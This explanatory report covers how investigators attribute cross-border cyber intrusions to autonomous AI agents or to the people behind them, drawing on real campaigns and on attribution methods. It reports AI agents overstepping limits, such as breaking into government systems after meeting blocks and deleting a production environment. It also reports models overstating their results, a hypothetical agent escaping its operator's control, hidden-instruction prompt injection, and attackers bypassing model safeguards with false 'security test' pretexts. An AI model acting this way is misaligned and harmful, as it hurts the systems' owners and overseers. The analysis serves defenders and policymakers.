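# Attributing Cross-Border Harm to an Autonomous AI or to the People Behind It

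## What attribution means when the attacker may be an AI

Attribution means determining who is answerable for an act. In computer security the act is usually a network intrusion, and the victim wants to know which machine the attack came from, who was behind it and on whose behalf. Investigators could once assume that a person had chosen each step. Now a government may find that software running abroad tried one way after another into its systems, got in and copied what it found, without a human choosing each step. The government still has to decide whom to hold answerable.

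Australia faced this problem in June 2026. According to Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*, an agent of the US company OpenAI was researching public spending on health care, ran into blocks, and broke into the government's Medicare statistics portal and three other government systems. According to the available accounts, nobody had told it to. The Australian government has criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the breach. OpenAI did come forward, but victims cannot count on a company doing so.

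An AI agent is an AI model that is given a goal and tools, such as a browser, a code interpreter or credentials, and chooses its own steps. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model drafts a plan, picks a tool, runs it, evaluates the outcome and decides what to do next, sometimes for dozens of actions without human input. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it its task. The developer is the organisation that trained the agent's model. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs agents on its own models in training. An agent is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer and operator did not want.

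### From the machine to the sponsor

A victim who asks who is responsible may mean the machine, the person who launched the intrusion, or the party ultimately to blame. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates these with a hypothetical attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a compromised computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. The intruder is George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's head recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who mentioned some trouble with a facility in San Francisco. One could make a plausible case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Forensics may lead to George's computer, but it cannot establish whom he was acting for.

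If an agent takes George's place, the chain has four links: the machine, the agent, the operator, and the sponsor, meaning the state or organisation (if there is one) that the operator works for. The developer is not part of this chain, though its records may connect the agent to the operator. Identifying one link does not necessarily reveal the next. Scientific American reported that when agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could tell that an autonomous system had done it but not which model it ran on.

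Tracing an agent to its operator is the new step in attribution, and often the hardest for the victim to take alone. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the owner of a probed system has a record of the agent's requests but no information about who deployed it. The number of agents one person can run adds to the difficulty. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite Moltbook, a social network for agents, where 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each.

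Investigators may identify the operator and still not know the sponsor. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes separate findings on whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. It treats the question of command as unresolvable in a case involving China, where a US government advisory identifies the actor but no public record documents the chain of command for offensive operations.

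The extra link also weakens an assumption of the older method. As Lin describes it, attribution usually becomes a concern once investigators have concluded that there was foul play, which they often infer from the behaviour itself because some things hardly ever happen to a computer by accident. An agent's behaviour on a victim's network looks deliberate because the agent chose each step to get further in, but this no longer shows that any person wanted the intrusion. Investigators therefore also have to establish whether there was foul play at all.

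### Technical, political and legal attribution

Lawyers and diplomats instead divide attribution by the kind of finding. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*. Technical attribution uses forensic tools to establish an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure. Political attribution is a public or strategic declaration of who is responsible, often based on intelligence or geopolitical judgement. Legal attribution treats conduct as the act of a state under the law of state responsibility, most of which appears in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles.

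Technical, political and legal attribution go wrong for different reasons. In *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, Kastelic (2022) notes that planted evidence can deceive the forensic analyst, politicians may decide before the investigation is over, and lawyers can wrongly assume that a state is responsible for whatever originates in its territory.

Investigators can also produce detailed technical attribution without any official political attribution, even when nobody has made a mistake. In August 2026 Taiwan announced that hackers had attacked its government agencies in July, combining manual work with AI agents. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the digital ministry described its investigation of the sources, methods and scope as complete. The ministry referred to an "overseas source"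 and did not mention China. A day earlier the Israeli security firm Dream had described what appears to be the same campaign, after recovering an archive of the attackers' files. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, the operators' messages were in Simplified Chinese, and Dream thought a connection to China highly probable but did not attribute the campaign to any group or country.

Governments can also name a culprit without making a legal case. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 public attributions by four states, 109 of them by the United States. Canada's official position, as reproduced by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, is that states have no obligation to publish the basis of an attribution. Chen and colleagues stress that a declaration cannot by itself justify countermeasures,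 which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoing state comply. Countermeasures require a prior wrong that is legally attributable to that state.

Legal attribution can succeed even when much about the individuals remains unknown. A state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military cyber officer who uses official infrastructure to disable another country's power grid without authorisation. An injured state that can trace an operation to such a unit must show that the unit itself acted, rather than an outsider using its machines, but does not have to prove that anyone above the officer approved the operation.

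The Australian breach is the reverse case. The agent and the company behind it are known, and the prime minister has spoken publicly about the incident, but a private company's conduct does not automatically count as the conduct of the United States.

### Four explanations for one intrusion

Suppose that a health ministry's server log holds the following. At 02:14 an address at a commercial hosting firm in a neighbouring country asks for a table of hospital budgets, and the server refuses. Over the next forty minutes the same address sends about 900 requests. It varies the query, finds a forgotten test server and logs in there with a password that a contractor had left in a public code repository. It copies the budget table and a file of 3,000 staff records, then disconnects. The requests come less than three seconds apart on average and each failure leads to a reworked attempt, so the ministry's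 analysts conclude that an AI agent was at work. They can explain the log in four ways:

1. *State direction.* A foreign intelligence service wanted the staff records and set the agent on the ministry. The request for budgets was cover.
2. *Criminal direction.* A gang gave the agent a list of ministries and told it to bring back anything saleable.
3. *Overreach.* A consulting firm asked its agent to compare hospital spending. The agent met a refusal, went around it, and copied the staff file because it lay in the same folder.
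4. *Lost control.* The agent slipped out of its operator's reach weeks ago and now runs on servers that nobody supervises, gathering data and passwords that help it to keep running.

Every line of the log is compatible with all four. They differ in what instruction the agent was following, if any, and whether someone could still have withdrawn it, but the ministry's server records neither. The style of the attack may not help much. Analysts often recognise a hacking group by its habitual techniques, but *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that these may converge as different attackers adopt the same agents.

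In both state and criminal direction, a human ordered the harm or knowingly set it up, so telling them apart is mostly an old problem about people. The security company Trend Micro tracks a group that broke into six Mexican government bodies around the turn of 2026 with the help of an AI agent. Whether such a case counts as state or criminal direction depends on who is behind the group, and studying the agent may reveal nothing about that. When there isn't enough evidence to tell, officials may use a default. Just Security describes a US memo under which a foreign hacking group counts as criminal unless intelligence shows that it belongs to a foreign government or works wholly under one's direction. This default is a policy rule for deciding which groups private firms may act against under a US programme, and a group it classes as criminal may still have a state sponsor.

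Hijacking an agent is also a form of direction. Csernatoni and Pawlak imagine a company's agent that gathers reports on security threats and reads a web page with hidden instructions to extract credentials and send them to an outside server. If the agent follows them, whoever planted the instructions has directed it, and whether this is state or criminal direction depends on who that was. The company operates the agent and may have been careless, but it did not order the harm. An investigator who traces the agent only to its operator will accuse the wrong party.

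Overreach and lost control both produce undirected acts, which are harmful acts that no human ordered, even if a human set the task. They differ in whether the operator can still stop or steer the agent. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes an institution's legitimately deployed agent that exceeds its intended parameters from an agent that escapes its original environment and acquires resources by itself. As a real example of the first, it cites a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt a production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026, before the largest incidents of that summer became public, that current systems had not fully demonstrated the capabilities needed for the second, though the gap was narrowing rapidly.

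A misaligned agent may still be under its operator's control. It may use means that the operator never wanted, yet stop as soon as the operator notices. An agent can also do harm without being misaligned. For example, an agent that steals records for an intelligence service is doing what its operator wants.

### Who acted, and why

If the ministry learns that a consulting firm ran the agent, it knows who acted but not whether the agent exceeded its instructions or the firm is a front whose staff ordered the attack. People often conflate these two questions because, with human intruders, answering one largely answers the other.

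*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reviews agent incidents from 2026 and gives separate ratings for confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions and confidence in the stated reason. Thirteen of the sixteen entries in its table have high confidence on the actor, but only one, an academic experiment on pricing, has high confidence on the cause. The gap is partly due to selection, since the review left out human-directed misuse and relied largely on what developers chose to disclose. An intrusion whose agent nobody could identify would seldom reach such a list, so a victim who starts with only a log should not be reassured by these figures.

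In four incidents, Claude models made by the US developer Anthropic reached outside systems during security exercises. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards finding that they were in a simulation. Lemieux and Abouzeid write, "Attribution never changed; only the causal explanation did."

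A human's reasons and orders help an injured state judge whether another state is responsible. The causes of the AI agent's own behaviour matter most when no human gave an order, because they indicate whether the same thing is likely to happen again.

### How much the agent decides

Someone may have directed an attack even if it was highly autonomous. Autonomy is a matter of degree, so it helps to ask separately who chose the target, the method and the timing.

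A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Nobody supervises each infection, but the worm's author wrote the rules by which it spreads. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which concerns civilians who take part in hostilities, says the causal link to the author arguably remains intact because the worm executes decisions the human encoded. The analogy to a worm fails when an AI agent makes its own decisions.

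How far attribution breaks down depends on which decisions the AI agent makes. In 2025 hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an attack framework that worked without direct human involvement in tactical execution, and Csernatoni and Pawlak say the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation without human guidance. But the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* describes the targets as "pre-selected". Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. If that is right, a state directed the campaign while the AI had a great deal of autonomy in method, and the AI's share of the work is a poor guide to who is answerable for it.

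In the Medicare breach, humans contributed much less, only a research topic. The target, method and timing of the break-in all emerged as the agent worked around the blocks it met.

A vague order falls between these cases. Lin observes that leaders of decentralised organisations often state an intent and leave the execution to subordinates, one of whom may then do "too much". AI agents make it easy to give orders in the same way. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that much apparent autonomy is an agent filling gaps in its instructions, and that the two are hard to tell apart from outside. An official who tells an agent with hacking tools to "find out what the ministry is planning" has not specified a server, technique or time. Whether he has knowingly set up a break-in depends on what he expected the agent to do with those tools, which his instruction alone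 may not show.

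## How investigators trace a cyber operation to people

Investigators developed their methods against human intruders. They collect traces from the victim's network, group intrusions that resemble each other, match them to hackers they already track, and try to find out whom those hackers work for. They then state how confident they are and decide what to publish. The order can vary. For example, an intelligence agency may hear about an operation before the victim notices anything and look for traces afterwards.

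*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. Technical analysts investigate how the intrusion happened. Operational analysts combine the technical findings with other information to develop competing explanations of what the attacker was doing. At the strategic level, officials and senior analysts judge who was responsible and why. Certainty tends to fall at each level, because a computer's memory may hold the commands an intruder typed but not the reason for them. The effort put into attribution depends on the damage, and an organisation that sees no obvious harm may fix the security hole and never look for the culprit.

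### Collecting traces and grouping intrusions

An investigation usually starts from an indicator of compromise, a technical sign that someone has broken in. The indicator may be a single item, such as an internet address or a hash, which is a short string computed from a file that analysts can use to recognise the same file on another machine. It may also be a pattern of behaviour, such as deceptive emails to junior staff followed by unauthorised connections to other computers on the network.

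To compare one intrusion with another, analysts need a common way of recording them. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, break an intrusion into events and describe each event by four features, which they draw as the corners of a diamond:

- *Adversary*: the person or organisation that uses a capability against the victim.
- *Capability*: the tools and techniques used, from guessing passwords by hand to sophisticated automated methods.
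- *Infrastructure*: the communication structures through which the adversary delivers the capability, controls it and gets results out, such as internet addresses, domain names and email accounts.
- *Victim*: the people or organisation targeted, and the machines and accounts attacked.

The analysts at the hypothetical health ministry can fill in three corners of the diamond. The victim is the ministry and its forgotten test server, the capability is the reworked queries and the leaked password, and the infrastructure is the address at the hosting firm. The adversary corner stays empty, as Caltagirone and colleagues expect for most events when they are discovered.

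In the basic diamond, no line joins victim and adversary directly, so analysts have to go through the infrastructure or the capability, which they call pivoting. The ministry's analysts might check which other organisations the same address contacted, find a tool that the intruder left at one of them, and search for that tool elsewhere. This may eventually lead them to a server that somebody paid for. They have to be careful with the first address, because the machine that appears to be the attacker's typically belongs to somebody else, and attackers can use the victim of one event as infrastructure for the next.

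Formally, an event is a list of pairs, in which each feature has its own confidence value *c*:

E = ⟨⟨adversary, c₁⟩, ⟨capability, c₂⟩, ⟨infrastructure, c₃⟩, ⟨victim, c₄⟩, …⟩

The remaining entries include the time, the phase of the intrusion and its result. Analysts link the events between one adversary and one victim into an "activity thread", and collect threads and events that share features into an "activity group". They have to choose which shared features count, and Rid and Buchanan report that security companies choose differently, so one company may see a larger campaign than another in the same intrusions.

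Analysts can then compare the new activity with that of groups they already track. They often call a group that runs long, multi-stage campaigns an advanced persistent threat, or APT, and give it a number. APT1, for example, is a group of Chinese hackers known for carelessly reusing its techniques and servers. An APT number is a label for similar activity, and analysts may use it for years without knowing any member's name.

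### The habits behind the clues

Investigators can match an intrusion to a known group largely because people save effort, keep regular hours and forget things. For example, setting up servers and domain names takes time and money, so hackers often reuse them, and a shared server can connect two break-ins that otherwise look unrelated. A rented server may also lead investigators to the provider's registration records, while a hijacked one belongs to someone who may not have noticed anything.

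Programmers also reuse code. Researchers were reasonably certain that the people who wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had also written the spying program Duqu, because the two programs shared key modules that were not widely available. Shared code is much weaker evidence when anyone can download it. It can also lead investigators to a supplier instead of the intruder. The security company FireEye described "digital quartermasters" who provide the same software to several hacking groups.

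The hours when intruders are active can suggest their time zone, provided that they work a regular schedule. In 2014 the United States indicted five officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Prosecutors said the officers ran their control servers during business hours in Shanghai and turned them off over lunch, at night and at weekends. The company CrowdStrike attributed another campaign to Russia because the attackers had compiled most of their software during the Russian working day.

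People leave language clues when they name things in the language they think in and keep their computers on the usual settings. In 2014 the Russian security company Kaspersky described spying software called Careto, whose control servers were in countries such as Malaysia and Austria. Its developers had worked on machines set to Spanish and named an encryption key after a Spanish swear phrase, which Kaspersky's researchers thought a non-native speaker would be very unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan warn that timing and language clues are easy to fake, though investigators still use them to support conclusions reached by other means.

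Investigators can often infer what an intruder wanted from the choice of targets, assuming that people steal what they can use or what their employer has asked for. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, while files on military strategy suggest an intelligence service. This evidence doesn't help distinguish between suspects with the same interests, and several governments may want the same files.

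Much of the most convincing published evidence comes from mistakes. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised the site and asked for technical help under the same username, and one of his requests for help included an email address containing his real name. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous forgot to switch on the software that hid his IP address before joining a chat that the FBI was watching. Investigators rely on people getting tired, forgetting precautions and reusing names from their private lives in their work. Careful organisations make fewer such mistakes than lone activists, so this evidence is scarcest for the most capable intruders.

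### From the group to its sponsor

All of these clues may identify a group without showing who gave it orders. Signals intelligence, such as intercepted calls and emails, can show an order being given, because people who organise something together have to communicate. A human source, such as an employee of the organisation, may know of orders that never crossed a network. This depends on colleagues knowing about each other's work and on one of them being willing to tell an outsider.

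American investigators needed both forensic data and other intelligence in Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies that came to light in 1998. The FBI was initially overwhelmed. Defense Department analysts joined in early 1999 and added signals intelligence, human sources and old overhead images to the FBI's forensic data. They used the images to check whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment at suspected buildings. According to Rid and Buchanan, this wider evidence let investigators attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

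Private companies rarely have such sources, but they can sometimes identify an organisation through one of its members. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley of CrowdStrike was studying break-ins by someone using the name "cpyy". Registration data connected the name to Chen Ping. Hartley then found Chen's online photo album, where a folder named "office" contained photos of military hats and a building. He identified the building as the Shanghai headquarters of a PLA unit. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing, although they note that some leading security firms are sceptical of research into individuals.

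Where such evidence is missing, investigators may rely on what they already believe. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who discover that a few local Shia activists carried out an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The officials might assume that Iran ordered it, even if they had found nothing connecting the activists to Tehran.

### Olympic Destroyer

Attackers know which clues investigators look for, and some plant false ones. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, so visitors could not print tickets, and Wi-Fi failed for reporters at the opening ceremony. Analysts soon found similarities to several groups, and Talos, the security research arm of the US company Cisco, examined each one.

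Some features of Olympic Destroyer pointed to the Lazarus Group, which is associated with North Korea. One file name resembled those in an earlier bank theft, which Talos considered a weak clue. Like the software of a Lazarus offshoot, Olympic Destroyer erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. This was stronger evidence, but earlier reports had described the technique, so anyone could have copied it. The group APT3 had used a password-stealing tool that matched 18.5 percent of the code, but that tool was built on Mimikatz, a free program. A function for generating encryption keys had previously appeared only in the malware of a different group, APT10. The program also contained unused fragments of a public attack tool, perhaps included to suggest a link to NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017. Talos concluded that the software alone was not enough to attribute the attack unambiguously.

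Kaspersky's researchers describe a clue that seemed much better on the company's research blog, Securelist. Microsoft's development tools write a hidden record, the Rich header, into most Windows programs. It lists the tools used to build the program and how many components each contributed. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus sample, which suggested that the same people had built both programs on the same system.

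The researchers then compared the header with the rest of the file. The header indicated that the program's developers had used Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's toolset. But the program referred to a system library that did not exist when that version came out, and its start-up code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header, so someone must have copied the Lazarus header into the file.

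A second sample supported this conclusion. According to its timestamp, it was created at 10:42 GMT on the day of the attack, less than two hours after the attackers wiped computers at hotels in Pyeongchang. It lacked the original's sixty-minute delay before shutdown, and its Rich header appeared genuine. The researchers inferred that the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to add the fake header.

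Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* did not identify who had framed Lazarus, but it noted that the attackers had used a hosting provider and a privacy service previously used by Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six Russians, whom the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) identifies as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, prosecutors also alleged that the hackers had written the malware to look like Lazarus's work. An indictment is an accusation, but this one named individuals, which the malware analysis alone had not done.

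### Turla and the Iranian hackers

Investigators can also draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine clue. In 2017 and 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus, that it had seen the Turla group use. After studying more victims with the US National Security Agency (NSA), it concluded that the tools were very likely Iranian. NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) describes how Turla had taken them over.

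On some victims' machines, an address linked to Iranian hackers appeared to have installed the tool, and an address linked to Turla connected to it later. Turla needed the tool's cryptographic keys to do this. This evidence alone might have meant that the two groups were working together. But investigators also recovered a log from one victim in which Turla had recorded the results of scanning more than 3,500 addresses for another Iranian backdoor, a hidden way into a compromised machine. A partner could have asked the Iranians for a list, so the search indicated that Turla understood the tools but did not know where they all were.

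Turla had also broken into the Iranian group's systems and copied files, lists of victims, access credentials and a record of what the Iranian hackers had typed. The agencies judged that the Iranians were "almost certainly not aware of, or complicit with" the use of their tools. According to Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks*, the case was believed to be the first publicly known one of its kind.

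The advisory describes Turla's aim as gathering intelligence and does not claim that the group wanted Iran to be blamed. A victim who found only the Iranian tool could still have accused the wrong state. Comparing many victims' cases prevented this mistake, but few victims can make that comparison on their own.

### How sure is "high confidence"?

When investigators announce a conclusion, they usually say how sure they are, but people often confuse the two scales involved. Words such as "likely" express the probability that a judgement is true. In the US intelligence community's published standards, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. A confidence level describes the basis for the judgement, such as how good the sources are, whether they agree independently, and how much rests on assumption. An analyst could therefore have high confidence that the chances of something are about even. When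 the NCSC "assesses with high confidence" that the GRU attacked the 2018 Games, in the statement quoted in Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*, it is describing the strength of its evidence and gives no percentage.

A stated level of confidence also applies only to a specific claim. Talos had "moderate confidence" that Olympic Destroyer was the malware used at the Games, which is a separate question from who wrote it. Suppose investigators think there is a 90 percent chance that a known group carried out an intrusion and, if it did, an 80 percent chance that it was acting for a particular government. If they have no other evidence against that government, the chance that it was behind the intrusion is only 72 percent. An intercepted order connecting the government directly to the intrusion could raise this figure a great deal.

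Small differences in wording can also matter. The British and American versions of the Turla advisory, published on the same day, are nearly identical. But the NCSC describes the group as "suspected to be Russia-based", while NSA (2019) calls it "widely reported to be associated with Russian actors". Neither description accuses the Russian state.

### Publishing the evidence, and the Sony dispute

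Governments often have better evidence than they publish. If they quote an intercepted message, the people who sent it will change how they communicate, and a detail known to only a few people may expose an informant. Talos points out that organisations with signals or human intelligence may therefore be the least likely to share what they know. Canada sees no legal duty to publish the evidence, and according to Chen and colleagues, no state that has published a position on international law in cyberspace accepts one.

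The Sony Pictures case shows the drawbacks this secrecy can have. In November 2014 hackers wiped the company's computers and leaked its emails and unreleased films. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea. It said the malware resembled earlier North Korean malware, including in its code and how it deleted data, and that the infrastructure overlapped too. The FBI also said it couldn't share everything because it had to protect its sources and methods.

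Independent security researchers objected that other hackers could have reused the code and routed their traffic through the same IP addresses, and some suspected a former employee. In January 2015 the FBI's director replied that the hackers had "got sloppy" and several times connected directly from addresses that only North Koreans used. Later that month the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since before the attack, which would explain why officials were so sure. The Justice Department did not unseal a detailed criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer until September 2018.

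The critics had reasonable doubts about the evidence they were shown, even if the FBI was right. Code similarities and shared IP addresses are among the easier clues to fake, and the hackers behind Olympic Destroyer later imitated Lazarus, the group that investigators blame for the Sony attack. The FBI asked outsiders to trust that its unpublished evidence was better. Allies with their own intelligence may accept this, but a sceptical public or a neutral state has little it can check.

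Rid and Buchanan argue for publishing more detail than intelligence agencies are inclined to. Details make an accusation more credible, let outside experts correct or extend the analysis, and help other organisations block the same attackers. The attackers' reaction can also be informative. The hackers behind Careto dismantled their operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report, whereas a slow shutdown might mean that a large bureaucracy had to approve it. Publication has a drawback even when it puts no secret source at risk, because it shows attackers which mistakes to avoid.

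### When human groups use AI

AI tools weaken several of these clues even when people are directing the operation. An agent can work through the night and write fluently in many languages. It can also write new code for each target, so its operator has less need to reuse old programs. *Synthetic APTs* argues that groups that use the same agents may come to share techniques.

The skill and manpower behind an attack also become less useful for identifying the attacker. Investigators could narrow the list of suspects for Stuxnet because its developers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably real ones to test it on, which hardly anyone but a government could obtain. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* expects that AI may eventually give a mid-tier criminal group hacking skills now reserved for an elite NSA unit. It cites tests by the security firm Irregular, in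 which leading models' success rate on expert-level hacking problems rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to 60 percent by late that autumn. Investigators could then learn less from difficult code about who wrote it, although an attack that requires rare machinery or secret plans would still narrow the list of suspects.

The scale of an operation may mislead investigators in the same way. One person with many AI agents could attack the same target repeatedly, a pattern that investigators have taken as a sign of a large, poorly coordinated organisation. Just Security also describes small AI models that attackers install on a victim's machine to make decisions without outside guidance. Google has reported early versions of such malware. If attackers send fewer commands, investigators have less traffic to trace back to them.

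These arguments are mostly about what AI makes possible, and they do not show how often investigators now name the wrong group. People still choose targets, pay for servers and talk to each other, as the operators' messages from the Taiwan campaign show. Investigators also have AI tools. Chen and colleagues expect these to help with large volumes of data, but caution that an accuser must still be able to explain each step from the data to the conclusion.

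Signals intelligence and human sources depend least on how the intrusion was carried out. If an official told a contractor to send an AI agent into the health ministry, an intercepted call or an informant could reveal the order even if the agent behaved little like a person. If the ministry's investigators found no evidence of an order, they would have to decide whether they had missed it or the agent had acted without one.

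## Signs that an AI agent was, or was not, under human direction

Most victims have no intercepted call or informant. The analysts at the hypothetical health ministry have only their server's log and whatever they can look up about the address the requests came from. From these, they have to work out whether an AI agent broke in and, if so, whether a human directed it. They may recognise an agent, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but someone may still have ordered the intrusion even if no human seems to have carried it out.

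### Recognising an agent

The requests to the ministry came about every three seconds, which is poor evidence of an agent because ordinary scanning programs are much faster. The intruder also reworked the attempt after each refusal, which is better evidence because a simple program repeats itself or works through a list. A person could adapt in the same way but would struggle to keep it up for 900 requests in forty minutes.

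Bollinger and colleagues looked for signs that outsiders could use to detect an AI system acting outside human control. They interviewed 14 practitioners anonymously, from fields including AI security, cybersecurity operations and human rights investigations, and identified twelve observable traces. They rated each trace on how feasible it is to detect and how valuable it is for detection. The table lists eight of the twelve, including all those rated high in value. The other four concern sources such as procurement records and databases of AI incidents.

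| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, posted by users, of an AI disobeying or manipulating people | High | High |
| Effort out of proportion to the task, or capability out of proportion to the goal | High | High |
| Traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of the system elsewhere | Low (high if regulators can get the data) | High |
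| Odd decisions, or a whole attack carried out without outside help | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in how agents set up servers and domain names | Medium | Medium |
| Round-the-clock or inhumanly fast activity | Medium | Low |

The rating for transcripts is based on work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which collected more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted publicly and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming. This method is of little use to the ministry because whoever broke into its server is unlikely to post a transcript.

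Traffic to model providers is harder to hide. Many agents rely on a commercial model, so the machine running the agent has to contact the model's provider at every step of the agent's reasoning. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But the traffic passes between the agent's machine and the provider, so the ministry would never see it. The hosting firm in the neighbouring country might, though it would have to distinguish the agent's traffic from the similar traffic of ordinary software developers. An operator who runs the model on their own hardware produces no such traffic. The same director put the minimum for a frontier-level model at eight to sixteen specialised processors, which a government could easily afford.

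Bollinger and colleagues rated only one of the twelve traces, round-the-clock activity, as low in value. All three experts they asked about timing were sceptical. One described a long contest in which defenders noticed that automated attacks lacked the small irregularities of human timing, attackers added random delays, and defenders then tried to identify the algorithms behind the delays. Another expected a rogue AI to operate during office hours. The third thought an agent with plenty of time might have nothing to disguise, because it could divide its task into ordinary steps and carry them out at an ordinary pace.

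One interviewee, a software engineer with experience of AI products, thought it would be "futile to try and determine the differences" between agents and people, because agents increasingly use the same devices and interfaces. The engineer advised security teams to treat agents as they would human intruders. This is reasonable advice for stopping a break-in, and it helps explain why there is so little data. Another interviewee said that security teams do not currently track whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to their immediate job.

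Whether an AI agent was under human direction matters to a government deciding whom to accuse. Bollinger and colleagues caution that public data is better suited to spotting unusual behaviour than to tying it to a particular AI system, which they call "a harder and different problem".

### Looking for a human behind the agent

The three experts agreed that the best way to tell an autonomous AI from one that a human is misusing is to look at what it produces. One of them said that a human attacker does the minimum and might disguise one function of malicious code to make it harder for defenders to read, whereas an autonomous AI would disguise the entire codebase. He would also be suspicious of an intruder who used state-level techniques to pursue something trivial.

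To explain the reasoning behind such signs, Bollinger and colleagues borrow a formula from AI evaluation, p(*v* | π, θ). This is the probability of a behaviour *v*, given the circumstances π that an observer can see and the properties θ of the system that the observer cannot see. In this case the hidden property is whether a human directed the agent. Thoroughness is evidence of an undirected agent only if

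p(thorough | π, undirected) > p(thorough | π, directed),

and it is strong evidence only if the difference is large.

Directed and undirected agents may well differ little in thoroughness. People do the minimum to save themselves effort, but a person who sends an agent does not have to do the work, so a directed agent can be as thorough as an undirected one.

Outsiders also have trouble judging whether an agent's action was out of proportion to its task, because they rarely know the task. Copying the ministry's staff file was excessive if the task was to compare hospital spending, but it was what the operator wanted if the task was to steal staff records. A foreign victim cannot compare the action with the task, though the operator can, and so can an institution watching its own agent.

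The study could not test these signs on real cases because it identified no confirmed attack by a rogue AI and excluded malicious use by humans. Several campaigns now allow a partial test, because agents did much of the work and investigators still found a human behind them.

### Automated campaigns with people behind them

In 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, humans set the objectives and rough constraints, and the system handled reconnaissance, break-ins, movement between machines and data collection. The activity could look to a target like the work of a busy engineer on its own staff.

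Although the AI did most of the work, people had to step in at certain points. Claude regularly overstated what it had achieved and claimed access it did not have, so someone had to check whether the stolen credentials worked. Dagens PS's *Cyberattacker ökar kraftigt när hackare tar hjälp av AI* reports that the attackers also misled the model by posing as security consultants carrying out legitimate tests.

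Anthropic found the people behind the campaign because it could see how they were using Claude, which the targets could not. Outsiders had to take much of its account on trust. Security researchers criticised the company for publishing no indicators of compromise, which other organisations could have compared with their own logs. Anthropic also published little of the evidence for its view that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

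The security firm Dream recovered an archive of 1,395 files from the Taiwan campaign of July 2026. HotNews.ro's *Agenți AI au atacat agenția de siguranță nucleară a Taiwanului* summarises Dream's findings. Up to eight sub-agents, each with its own targets and techniques, attacked in twelve waves between 1 and 4 July. They solved every CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs) and guessed passwords based on employee ID numbers. They broke into 85 accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records.

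Two pieces of evidence pointed to human direction, though a victim who saw only those four days might have concluded that no human was involved. The archive contained documentation in Simplified Chinese, and according to TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, the attackers told the models that the intrusion was a routine test of cyber readiness, to get around their safeguards. This pretext is better evidence than the language, since an operator with an innocent task has no reason to lie to the model about it, while a model can also write notes in Simplified Chinese. Investigators still have to check that the claim was false, because the Claude models that reached outside systems in Anthropic's four incidents were taking part in real security exercises.

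The manual work that Taiwan's digital ministry reported also points to a human. Blanchard and Satter report that Dream declined to share the data, so outsiders cannot check the company's reading of the archive.

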